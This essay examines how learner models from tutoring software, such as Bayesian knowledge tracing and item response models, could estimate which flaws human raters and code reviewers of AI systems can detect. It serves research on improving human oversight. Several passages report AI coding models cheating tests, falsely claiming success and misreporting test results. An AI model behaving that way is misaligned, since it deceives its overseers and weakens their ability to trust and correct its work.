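# Estimating what human overseers of AI understand: learner models from tutoring systems applied to raters and evaluators

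## What overseers are asked to judge, and why their understanding is hidden

An overseer of an AI system is a person whose judgements help to train it, evaluate it or approve what it does. Many are raters, who score, label or compare large numbers of outputs, usually for pay. Others are engineers who approve code that an AI system wrote, or auditors who investigate its suspicious actions. Their employers keep the judgements but usually know little about what each person is able to judge. Teachers similarly have to infer what a pupil knows from the pupil's answers. For three decades, designers of tutoring software have tried to do this with learner models, which are statistical estimates of what a person knows that the software updates from what the person does. Few researchers have tried such models directly on the overseers of advanced AI, so most of the evidence on whether they would work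 there comes from students, crowd workers and theory.

### How human judgements reach an AI system

The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual process for a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers written by people. Then they show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Liu and colleagues give an example from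 PRISM, a public dataset, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred the answer of another, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose. Each answer has a hidden quality *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their qualities:

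P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two answers are equally good, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A is one unit better, the chance is about 73%, and if A is two units better, about 88%. Developers can't observe *r* directly, so they look for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This basic form, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, has no term for the rater. A specialist and a novice who both pick A therefore have the same effect on the estimate, and anything peculiar to either rater is absorbed into the answer's score.

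Human judgement can take forms other than preference comparisons, such as rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) presents rubrics as a remedy for single scores that nobody can interpret. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. An AI judge applied the criteria, and the resulting score served as the reward in training. People judged no individual answers, but an expert's mistake in a criterion would affect the scoring of every answer to that prompt.

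Developers also use human judgement to test finished systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. For auditing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, expects automated filters to flag suspicious actions by AI agents and a person to confirm any costly response. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda warns that this auditor may be reading unfamiliar code, in a stream of cases that are nearly all harmless. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the paid workforce as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent holders of advanced degrees. These workers probably can't all judge the same things.

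The difficulty grows as the systems improve. Scalable oversight refers to the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, and to the methods that address it. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The usual approach is to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones. Another AI system may assist the rater, or two systems may debate while a person decides which has the better case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, object that existing methods assume a person can judge each of the easier pieces correctly, when experts will disagree about some of them. If they are right, these methods also depend on knowing what the human rater can judge. Volume is a problem even when people can judge each item. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026),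 in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect the amount to overwhelm human reviewers long before the content goes beyond expert understanding.

### Four ingredients of one judgement

Ana, an invented rater, checks code changes written by an AI system. For each change, she reads the altered lines, the system's summary of what it did and its account of the tests it ran, then approves or rejects the change. She looks for three kinds of flaw: logic errors that make the program compute something other than what the task required, new security holes, and misreported test results, such as a claim that every test passed when the system had skipped the one that failed.

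These are all plausible. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests and another that found developers trust such code too much and skip critical review. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim it had done work it hadn't.

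Suppose Ana approves a code change that builds a database query from whatever a user types, which can let an attacker insert commands. Her employer sees only the approval. Ana may never have learnt to recognise this kind of vulnerability, or she may have missed it because she was skimming at the end of the day. She may have noticed it and thought it tolerable in a tool that only three colleagues will use. Or the change may have been safe because code elsewhere cleans the input, and Ana knew this. The approval is consistent with a lack of competence, a lack of effort, a difference in values or a good output, which would call for training, shorter shifts, clearer instructions or no response, respectively.

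Of the ingredients, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) come closest to addressing effort in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They argue that a preference label records a judgement made in a particular state of attention and mood, and that stressful working conditions could shift what raters reward. This is a hypothesis, and they include a plan for testing it. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers look at harmful material, and much less comes from ranking answers.

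Values are harder to separate from competence, because the right separation depends on what the employer wanted from the rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, mostly had the first role. When choosing raters, the researchers considered agreement with their own labels, with a soft threshold of 75%. That criterion would make no sense for raters with authority, because their disagreement is part of what the designers asked for. Ana's job is mostly to supply evidence, such as whether a test passed, though it also involves judging how much risk an internal tool may carry, which is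 partly a matter of taste.

Some raters have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, and gave different ones months later. Asking a question twice can expose this, but it can't reveal that one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", because both will look reliable.

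### Why averaging removes only random error

Employers often answer doubts about single raters by collecting several judgements and averaging them. How well this works depends on the kind of error. Write the score that rater *i* gives as

score = q + b + e

where *q* is the true quality of the output, *b* is an error that all the raters tend to make on outputs of this kind, and *e* is an accident of the moment, different for each rater and zero on average. Over many raters the accidents cancel and the mean approaches *q + b*. The random error has gone. The systematic error *b* is exactly as large as it was with one rater, and the employer now has a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

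The same is true of votes, but the effect is larger. Suppose Ana and ten colleagues each recognise a certain logic error with probability 0.7, independently of one another. A majority of the eleven will catch it about 92% of the time. If each recognises a security hole with probability 0.4, a majority will catch it about 25% of the time, less often than any one of them would alone. With 101 such raters, the figure falls to about 2%.

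Raters' errors can also be random for each person and still be correlated, for instance when everyone works under the same deadline. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such correlation lowers the number of independent observations. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, a hundred raters provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for systematic error in two sets of real ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters who only added noise around the same average as everyone else should have changed the mean little, so the inconsistent raters differed systematically from the others. Without correct answers to compare against, the study could not show which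 group was nearer the truth. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) used simulated raters whose true preferences were known. Its method for combining scores coped with some noise, but did much worse when half the data came from raters who scored consistently too high or too low, or who compressed their scores into a narrow range.

Training may then make a shared error more harmful. Rewarding a system for approval does not train it to stop producing the flaws that its raters miss, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They argue this rather than measure it, but it follows fairly directly from how RLHF works. If Ana and her colleagues overlook unsafe database queries, the reward model will learn to treat such queries as acceptable.

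### Approval, agreement, accuracy and understanding

Because the hidden quantities are hard to measure, employers use ones they can count. The simplest is approval, which is whether Ana said yes. Agreement is how often she and the other raters give the same verdict. Accuracy is the share of her verdicts that are correct, which only someone who knows the correct verdicts can compute. Understanding, which is hidden, lets her explain why a change is flawed and recognise the same flaw in unfamiliar code.

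Agreement among raters is often a sign of accuracy when they err independently, but raters who share a gap in their training will also agree when they are wrong. Shared gaps are most likely where a task needs special knowledge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowds label simple images well but fail at questions such as whether health advice is clinically appropriate. Low agreement is at least a warning that the judgments may be unreliable. In a small experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers judged from text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to carry out its work, a task that was deliberately hard. Their agreement was 0.13 on a scale (Fleiss' kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the majority vote correctly identified none of the 15 responses that had complied.

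Accuracy can mislead too. Ana might reject every change longer than 200 lines. If long changes happen to contain most of the flaws this month, her score will be high, but it will drop sharply when the system starts to write shorter ones. An estimate of which flaws she recognises would be more useful to her employer than her score, because it would also apply to work she has not yet seen.

At the AI companies themselves, people seem increasingly to approve work without understanding it. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that the model did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor questions the people responsible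 for a piece of work, without AI assistance, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. If they failed, the work would stop until the team could explain it. An oral examination gives better evidence of understanding than a rater's clicks, but the proposal covers only a sample of important contributions. Each examination also takes an auditor's time, so it would be impractical to question Ana this way about each of several hundred verdicts.

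### Systematic human error as a research problem

UK AISI has turned the worry about shared error into a problem statement, which also appears in the call for research proposals from The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million. In it, one or more raters express preferences about a model's outputs, perhaps stating how confident they are, and perhaps with help from weaker AI systems. Developers use these judgements to align the model, even though it has more knowledge of the task than the raters do. The problem is how to design this process so that the outputs are good despite the raters' limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and "moral blind spots".

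Much of the argument here depends on the assumption that the outputs have a quality somebody could know in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time. Without that assumption, people's judgements could differ, but there would be no error to reduce. The assumption is easy to accept for Ana's work, since code eventually runs and attackers eventually find the security holes. It is harder to accept for judgements of political neutrality, where Coyne's third role, authority, may be the better description and disagreement over values needs separate treatment. Even when the quality is knowable in theory, Ana's employer may have no way to know it on the day her verdict goes into the training data.

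The research questions in the statement mostly concern the process around the raters, such as whether they should discuss a case before voting, how long they should take, and how an AI assistant should help. One question comes close to modelling the individual: whether developers should give less weight to people with poor calibration, whose confidence does not match how often they are right. None is about estimating which kinds of flaw each rater can detect. Cognitive scientists have begun to take an interest in the related question of what human feedback measures. It is one of four workshop themes in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues.

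A tutoring system is a program that estimates what a learner knows from their right and wrong answers, and uses that estimate to choose the next exercise or hint. Like Ana's employer, it cannot observe knowledge directly, and a pupil may guess correctly or know the method and slip. So its designers divide the subject into skills, and the system revises its estimate for each skill after every answer, a procedure called knowledge tracing. Ana's task also divides into skills. Following a program's logic, recognising an insecure pattern, and comparing a claim about tests with the test log are separate abilities, and she could be excellent at one and hopeless at another.

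A tutoring program can mark a pupil's solution to 3x + 5 = 20 at once because it already has the answer, 5. But when Ana approves a code change, her employer often has no correct answer to check her decision against, and if it had one, it would have little need for her review.

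## Tracing a skill from right and wrong answers

Suppose for now that Ana's employer has some correct answers. It slips code changes with planted flaws into her queue so that it can mark her verdicts on them as right or wrong. These tasks are called known-answer items, and finding enough of them is hard. With enough of them, the employer is in much the same position as a tutoring program and can use a method that those programs have used for decades.

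### From a theory of skill to a tutoring program

The method grew out of ACT*, a theory of how people acquire cognitive skills that John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed in the early 1980s and later revised as ACT-R. The theory separates facts that a person can state from the ability to use them. A pupil may be able to state that dividing both sides of an equation by the same number keeps them equal, but still not think of doing it when solving 2X = 12. In the theory, this pupil lacks a production rule, which pairs a situation with an action: if the goal is to find X and the equation has the form aX = b, then divide both sides by a. People can learn a fact by hearing it, but they acquire a production rule only by doing. A complex skill involves thousands of these rules, each fairly simple to learn.

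Anderson's group built tutoring programs largely to test this theory. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues recount in *Cognitive Tutors* (1995) that they began work in 1983 on one tutor for geometry proofs and another for the programming language LISP. A cognitive tutor contains production rules that can solve its problems in the ways its designers expect students to. If the theory was right, getting students to behave like the rules should teach them the skill. In a short course in 1984, students who used the LISP tutor took 30% less time than students who did the same exercises without it, and scored one standard deviation higher on the final test. A later algebra tutor made no difference. The group attributed this mainly to its screen layout, which looked nothing like the pencil-and-paper algebra on the test.

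The tutors use their rules in two ways, which *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) calls model tracing and knowledge tracing. Model tracing follows a student through a single solution. At each step, the program works out which rules apply and what action each would produce. If the student's action matches one of these, the program assumes that the student used that rule and accepts the step. Otherwise it flags an error. When an action could have had several purposes, the original LISP tutor asked the student to pick the intended one from a menu. Some later versions let students finish programs that the tutor did not recognise, then ran those programs on test cases. Only about 5% of the unrecognised programs worked, so the rules had missed few good solutions.

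In knowledge tracing, the program estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule and updates these estimates from problem to problem. It displays them as a set of bars called a skill meter and keeps giving the student problems until every bar in the section is high enough.

Model tracing would be hard to use for Ana. Her employer has her verdict and perhaps a log of the files she opened, but not her reasoning. Model tracing would also need a program that reviews code the way a good reviewer does, and such a program could probably do much of her job. Knowledge tracing needs only a sequence of answers marked right or wrong and a record of which skill each one required.

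### Dividing a task into skills

Writing that note means deciding what the skills are. In a cognitive tutor each skill is a production rule, and Anderson and colleagues had evidence that this was a sensible unit. A LISP programmer may type the same symbol by different rules in different contexts, and the group found that students' speed and accuracy improved with practice on the rule rather than on the symbol. They concluded that one can understand how people learn a complex competence by studying how they learn its components. Their evidence came from students of programming and geometry, where it is usually clear whether a step is correct. The task of judging an AI system's work may be harder to divide into components.

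The designers must then map tasks to skills. The map can be a table with a row for each task, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the task needs the skill. When a task needs two skills, a wrong answer doesn't show which one was missing. Cognitive tutors mostly avoid this problem by grading each step separately and tying it to one rule.

Ana's verdicts are coarser. To reject a change because the AI system misreported its tests, she has to find the test log, read it correctly and notice that it contradicts the summary. If she approves the change, she could have failed at any of these steps. Her employer could learn more from the same item by asking for separate verdicts on the program's logic, its security and the test report, each mapped to its own skill.

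Experts usually write the mapping by hand, which *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* lists as a drawback of the method. A language model can do some of this work. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o marked students' turns in tutoring conversations as correct or incorrect and assigned skills to them from a set of educational standards. Human experts rated its marking very highly and its choice of skills moderately to highly. But it chose from an existing list of skills, and someone would have to write such a list for oversight.

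### Four parameters and an update

Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced what became the standard procedure, Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). It treats a skill as either learned or not learned. Nobody can observe which, but four probabilities connect it to the answers:

- L₀, initial mastery: the chance that the person has the skill before the first task
- T, the learning rate: the chance that someone without the skill acquires it at each task
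- G, the guess rate: the chance of a right answer without the skill
- S, the slip rate: the chance of a wrong answer with the skill

Let L be the current estimate that the person has the skill. After an answer, the program first revises L by Bayes' rule, which compares how probable that answer was with and without the skill:

after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L′ = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

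It then allows for the possibility that the person learned the skill during the task:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

This value becomes the L for the next task. The model puts the chance that the next answer is right at L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, a prediction that anyone can check. Corbett and colleagues count a skill as mastered when L reaches 0.95. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching guide, only the first attempt at each item counts, and tutors usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer.

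For each skill, developers find the four values that best fit earlier learners' answers and load them into the tutor in advance. Corbett and colleagues also adjusted the values for each student, using a weight for each parameter that depended on how many errors the student had made so far.

### Ana's six right answers

Take Ana's ability to recognise a database query that lets an attacker insert commands. Suppose 30% of new raters can do this, so L₀ = 0.3, and T and S are both 0.1. She has to approve or reject, so guessing would be right half the time, and G = 0.5.

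She gets the first known-answer item right. The probability that she had the skill and used it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that she lacked it and guessed is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. So L′ = 0.27 / 0.62 = 0.435, and the learning step raises this to 0.435 + 0.565 × 0.1 = 0.492, compared with 0.3 before she answered.

Now suppose that Ana must also point to the flaw, and that each change has five places where it might plausibly be. Someone without the skill would find it about one time in five, so G = 0.2. The same arithmetic gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.659, and then 0.693 after the learning step. If she keeps getting items right, the estimates rise as follows:

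| Right answers in a row | Approve or reject (G = 0.5) | Locate the flaw (G = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.672 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.945 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.972 | above 0.999 |

She needs six right verdicts to pass 0.95, but only three if she has to locate the flaw, because a right answer multiplies the odds that she has the skill by (1 − S)/G. That factor is 1.8 when she only approves or rejects and 4.5 when she locates the flaw.

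The preference labels in RLHF are also two-way judgements. Even when a developer knows which of two answers is better, a rater's correct choice is weak evidence of competence, because a random choice would be correct half the time. For most preference labels, nobody has established which answer is better, so BKT cannot use them. Asking the rater to mark the faulty sentence or line would take longer per item, but each item would provide as much evidence as two or three of the simpler judgements.

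Wrong answers are more informative than right ones. In the two-way case, an error multiplies the odds that the rater has the skill by S/(1 − G) = 0.2, which cancels nearly three right answers. If Ana made her first mistake after five right answers, the estimate would fall from 0.945 to 0.797, and she would need three more right answers to pass. Many good raters will have a setback like this, because someone who has the skill and slips one time in ten has only a 53% chance of getting six right in a row.

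Some of the rise in the table comes from the learning step, which adds to the estimate after every task whether the answer is right or wrong, so that part isn't evidence of skill. In *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, van de Sande (2013) showed that if the answers are always wrong, the estimate settles at (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S). For Ana's two-way verdicts this is 0.125, so even after a long run of wrong verdicts the model would still give her a one-in-eight chance of having the skill. If T were zero, repeated wrong verdicts would bring the estimate close to zero, and she would need seven right verdicts to pass instead of six.

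The learning step makes sense in a tutor that corrects each mistake immediately. But Ana may never hear whether she was right, and the evidence on whether paid annotators improve with practice is mixed. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers who had each done more than 100 small tasks, such as describing images, and found that their accuracy changed very little over their whole time on the job. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) examined two workers with over 50,000 labels each. Their accuracy on one set of tasks was moderately correlated with their accuracy on neighbouring sets, which suggests that it drifted over time. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites one study in which annotators agreed less with their own earlier labels over time, and another in which their behaviour changed considerably under supervision. An employer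 that gives no feedback should probably set T close to zero until its own records show that its annotators improve.

### Values that fit the data and mean something else

Ana's four values are invented. A real employer would have to estimate them, which has proved the most troublesome part of the method.

Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed that very different parameter values can fit the same performance curve. In one example, 56% of students know the skill at the start and the others never guess right. In another, 1% know it and the others guess right 53% of the time. The learning and slip rates are the same in both. In both examples, about 53% of students get the first task right, and the average scores match on every later task. But the example without guessing implies that students need eight fewer practice opportunities to reach mastery, so how long a tutoring system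 keeps them practising depends on which values it uses.

van de Sande explained why. After j practice opportunities, the average share of right answers is

1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j

The average curve determines only three quantities, so it can't identify all four of the model's parameters. The guess rate G and initial mastery L₀ appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), so a higher guess rate can exactly offset lower initial mastery.

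Individual sequences of answers hold more information than the average. In Beck and Chang's example without guessing, a student who gets the first task right must have the skill, and will get the second wrong only through a slip. About 2.7% of students should get the first right and the second wrong, compared with 22.5% when guessing is frequent. A developer who keeps each student's answers in order can therefore tell the two cases apart. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) proved more generally, in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, that answer sequences determine all four parameters under mild conditions. Ana's employer therefore cannot use a chart of average rater accuracy by week to separate skilled raters from lucky ones, however many raters it covers.

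Doroudi and Brunskill think the real problem is that the best-fitting values can contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. For instance, if G and S add up to more than 1, a right answer lowers the estimate of mastery and a wrong one raises it. They showed that such values can arise when people don't learn the way BKT assumes. The fitting software then chooses parameters that match the data, and its output doesn't warn the user that they contradict their intended meaning.

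Beck and Chang got absurd values when they fitted BKT to data from 360 children who had read about 1.95 million words aloud to a reading tutor, treating each distinct word as a skill. For three words picked at random, the fitted model implied that a child would need 302 exposures to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". They addressed this by starting from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and then updated the estimates using the data. The figures fell to 24, 16 and 15, and the model predicted new answers slightly better.

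Other developers forbid implausible values. The Cognitive Tutor code that Beck and Chang examined capped the guess rate at 0.3, which would rule out Ana's approve-or-reject verdicts. A cap of 0.5 is also common, and would only just allow them. A rater without the skill may do better than a coin toss if flawed changes tend to look untidy. If G were 0.6, Ana's six right verdicts would bring the estimate to 0.926, short of the threshold. So an employer has to set the guess rate by measuring how often people known to lack the skill give the right verdict, not by counting the buttons on the screen.

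Researchers have recently tried to estimate BKT's parameters better while keeping them readable. *Optimizing Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with Neural Network Parameter Generation* uses a neural network to produce the values, partly to avoid degenerate ones. Most software returns a single best value for each parameter, with no indication of how uncertain it is. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents a package that returns a range of plausible values and carries the uncertainty through to the estimate of mastery. It could report how far Ana's 0.972 chance of having the skill might move if the guess rate were a little different.

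The package also has a hierarchical version, which may suit raters better. Each group's parameters (a group can be a single person) start from the population's values and move away from them as the group's data accumulate. A rater with four marked items would get an estimate close to the average, and one with four hundred would get an individual one. The estimates can still be wrong. In a demonstration with 100 simulated students, where the true forgetting rate was 0.01, the package estimated 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The simulated answers came from the same kind of model that the package was fitting, whereas real raters will not follow such a model.

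### Forgetting and partial mastery

That forgetting rate is an addition to the original model, in which a learned skill stays learned. The assumption was reasonable for a programming course, where Anderson and colleagues saw only a little forgetting between lessons. Ana might not meet an unsafe database query for months. The usual extension adds a probability F of losing the skill between one task and the next, so that the last step of the update becomes

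new L = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T

With F = 0.02, Ana would need eight right verdicts in a row instead of six. With F = 0.05 she could never pass, because the estimate cannot rise above 1 − F. Anyone who adds forgetting to the model has to reconsider the threshold too.

F is harder to estimate than to add to a model. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, built a more elaborate model with a separate forgetting rate for each topic and fitted it to the records of 25,000 learners on Junyi, an online learning platform. The fitted rates mostly reflected how often people got a topic wrong, not how quickly they forgot it. The rates were strongly correlated with topic difficulty (0.83), and the correlation barely changed when the researchers shuffled each learner's answers into random order, which should have destroyed any trace of forgetting.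 A model with one forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers equally well. When the researchers simulated learners who forgot every topic at the same speed, the fitted rates still correlated with difficulty (0.72).

The learners did forget, with accuracy at 75% when they returned to a topic within an hour and 59% after more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of the answers came after a gap of a day or more, so the other answers obscured the effect. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend planning the schedule, with rests and blocks of practice on a single topic, instead of collecting more data of the same kind. In simulations with such a schedule, their method recovered some information about the true rates, but only where forgetting visibly affected the answers. Ana's employer could do something similar with little extra work by holding back some known-answer items on database queries until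 a month or two after she passes.

BKT also assumes that a person either has a skill or doesn't. But Ana may spot an unsafe query when the code assembles it in one line, and miss it when the pieces come from different files. Pelánek, in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, points out that a threshold of 0.95 is meant to express certainty that she has the skill, but if skill comes in degrees, it mixes certainty with how much she knows. He simulated learners who improved gradually and fitted BKT to their answers. The fitted guess and slip rates were too high, and with the usual threshold BKT declared nearly all the learners competent before they were. Premature approval is a worse mistake for an overseer than for a pupil, because the pupil will be tested again.

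Pelánek's alternative divides mastery into several levels and uses two thresholds, one for the level that counts as good enough and one for how certain the program must be that the person has reached it. His comparison favoured this model because he used it to generate the simulated answers. He doesn't recommend that developers adopt it, and suggests that average performance with the number of attempts may sometimes work nearly as well. Ana's manager might find "right on 11 of 12 unsafe queries" more useful than 0.972.

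### What would count as a skill in oversight

Pelánek thinks the all-or-nothing assumption may be reasonable for very narrow skills, such as adding fractions with the same denominator. An equally narrow skill for Ana would look like the production rule "if the code builds a database query from user-typed text that hasn't been cleaned, reject the change." Security engineers could write many such rules, since software weaknesses are well catalogued.

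Testing each rule separately takes many items. With forty such rules and at least six known-answer items for each, Ana would have to judge at least 240 planted flaws before her employer had an estimate for security alone, or 120 if she located each one. Treating security as a single skill would take only a handful of items, but she could pass by recognising the common holes and never noticing a rare one. The hierarchical approach partly solves this by using results on one rule to inform the starting estimate for similar rules. That helps if raters who know one kind of hole usually know the others, which the employer would have to check.

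The setting of the test also matters. Anderson and colleagues decided that a tutor teaches problem solving in a particular interface, so they came to design the interface before the rules. Their algebra students had learned something that didn't carry over to paper. A rater who finds planted flaws in short, isolated snippets may likewise miss them in a long change that comes with a reassuring summary. Known-answer items would have to look like ordinary work, and the skill list would have to include what that work demands, such as deciding which of thirty files to open.

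Researchers have begun to try knowledge tracing on paid annotators. *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) uses it to estimate what crowd workers have learned from training tasks and to decide whom to keep. Those tasks have agreed answers. When raters instead judge which of two replies is kinder or more balanced, a skill list would mostly record the preferences of whoever wrote it. Some raters are meant to represent the public, and Coyne treats them as having authority rather than expertise. It is not obvious who would be entitled to write a skill list for them.

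Even for code, the list would have gaps. The designers of the LISP tutor could write down the rules because their program could solve every problem it set. An AI system that knows more than its overseers can make kinds of mistake that no engineer has described, and an AI model asked to draft the list may well leave out flaws it fails to recognise. Ana could then pass 0.95 on every skill in the list and still approve the same unlisted flaw each time it appeared.

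## Separating a rater's ability, a rater's severity and a task's difficulty

Knowledge tracing gives every task on a skill the same guess and slip rates, so six correct verdicts on blatant security holes raise the estimate of Ana's skill as much as six on subtle ones. Exam designers have long used item response models to handle this problem. In these models, the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person's ability and the item's difficulty.

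### Ability measured against difficulty

The simplest of these models comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It has one number for each person and one for each item:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model of preferences, with a person and an item in place of two competing answers. Someone with ability 1 has a 73% chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right, and a 27% chance with an item of difficulty 2. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, a logit being the natural logarithm of the odds. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary.

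Suppose Ana gets 60% of a set of subtle holes right, all of difficulty 2, while her colleague Ben gets 80% of a set of obvious ones right, all of difficulty 0. Ben's accuracy is higher, but the model estimates his ability at about 1.4 and hers at about 2.4, so she would get about 92% of his items right and he would get about 35% of hers. To make this comparison, their employer needs to know how hard the items are, which it can estimate from other people's answers to them.

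When raters can only approve or reject, the model must also allow for guessing. Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning meets Assessment*, describe a fuller version with a floor for guessing, a ceiling for slips and a parameter for how sharply an item separates strong people from weak ones. With a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 90%, the 73% and 27% above become 79% and 61%. The gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 18, so an employer would need many more verdicts to tell two raters apart.

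The model also helps with choosing items. In the Rasch model, the information in one answer is proportional to P(1 − P), which is highest when the person has an even chance of answering correctly. An item that Ana gets right 95% of the time gives her employer about a fifth as much information. Adaptive tests use this to pick each question based on the answers so far. Deonovic and colleagues note that these tests need a large pool of items, but known-answer items for overseers are scarce.

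Since Ana's skills may be uneven, multidimensional versions of the model give her one number per skill. In the version that Deonovic and colleagues set out, high ability in one skill makes up for low ability in another, which seems wrong for much of her work. If she can't read a test log, being good at program logic won't help her see that the AI system misreported its tests. Other versions don't allow this compensation and would probably suit overseers better.

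### Fixed ability and traced ability

Item response models were designed for exams, during which a person's ability hardly changes, so they suit an employer ranking applicants in one afternoon. Knowledge tracing is more suitable for following a rater over months.

Deonovic and colleagues found a link between Bayesian knowledge tracing and item response theory. If people can both learn and forget a skill, the share who have it eventually settles at T/(T + F), where T is the learning rate and F is the forgetting rate. This has the form of a Rasch model, with log T as the ability and log F as the difficulty. With T = 0.1 and F = 0.02, about 83% of raters would have the skill in the long run. The resemblance is only partial, because T and F both describe the skill, while ability in a Rasch model describes a person.

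An item response model can also let ability change over time. In the simplest version, a person's ability at each step is their ability at the previous step plus a random change. This could show that Ana had improved, but not why.

Factors models tie the change to practice. Galyardt and Goldin (2015), in *Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance*, compare the two best-known ones. The additive factors model counts earlier attempts:

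log-odds of a right answer = θ + β + γN

Here θ is the person's ability, β is how easy the skill is, N is the number of earlier attempts at it, and γ is how much each attempt adds. Performance factors analysis counts right answers (R) and wrong answers (W) separately:

log-odds of a right answer = θ + β + αR + ωW

For a rater with θ = 0 on a skill with β = −1 and γ = 0.2, the additive model predicts a 27% chance of a right answer on the first item and 73% after ten items, regardless of how many of the ten the rater got right. With α = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, performance factors analysis gives 83% for a rater who got eight of the ten right and 60% for one who got two right.

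The additive model assumes that everyone learns a skill at the same rate, since γ does not vary between people. Research on students gives this some support. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali) confirmed in a large sample that students using educational software learn at very similar rates, though estimates of how much the rates vary depend on which practice data analysts include. For overseers who get no feedback, N may measure only how long they have had the job.

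Plain counts also adapt slowly when someone gets worse, because the count of right answers never falls. Galyardt and Goldin give old answers less weight. In one of their examples, a student gets three answers right and then two wrong. After the two wrong answers, the plain count of successes is still 3, but a count that multiplies the weight of each answer by 0.7 at every step has fallen from 2.19 to 1.07. An employer would want something similar for a rater who became careless after months of reliable work.

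### The parts of a rating

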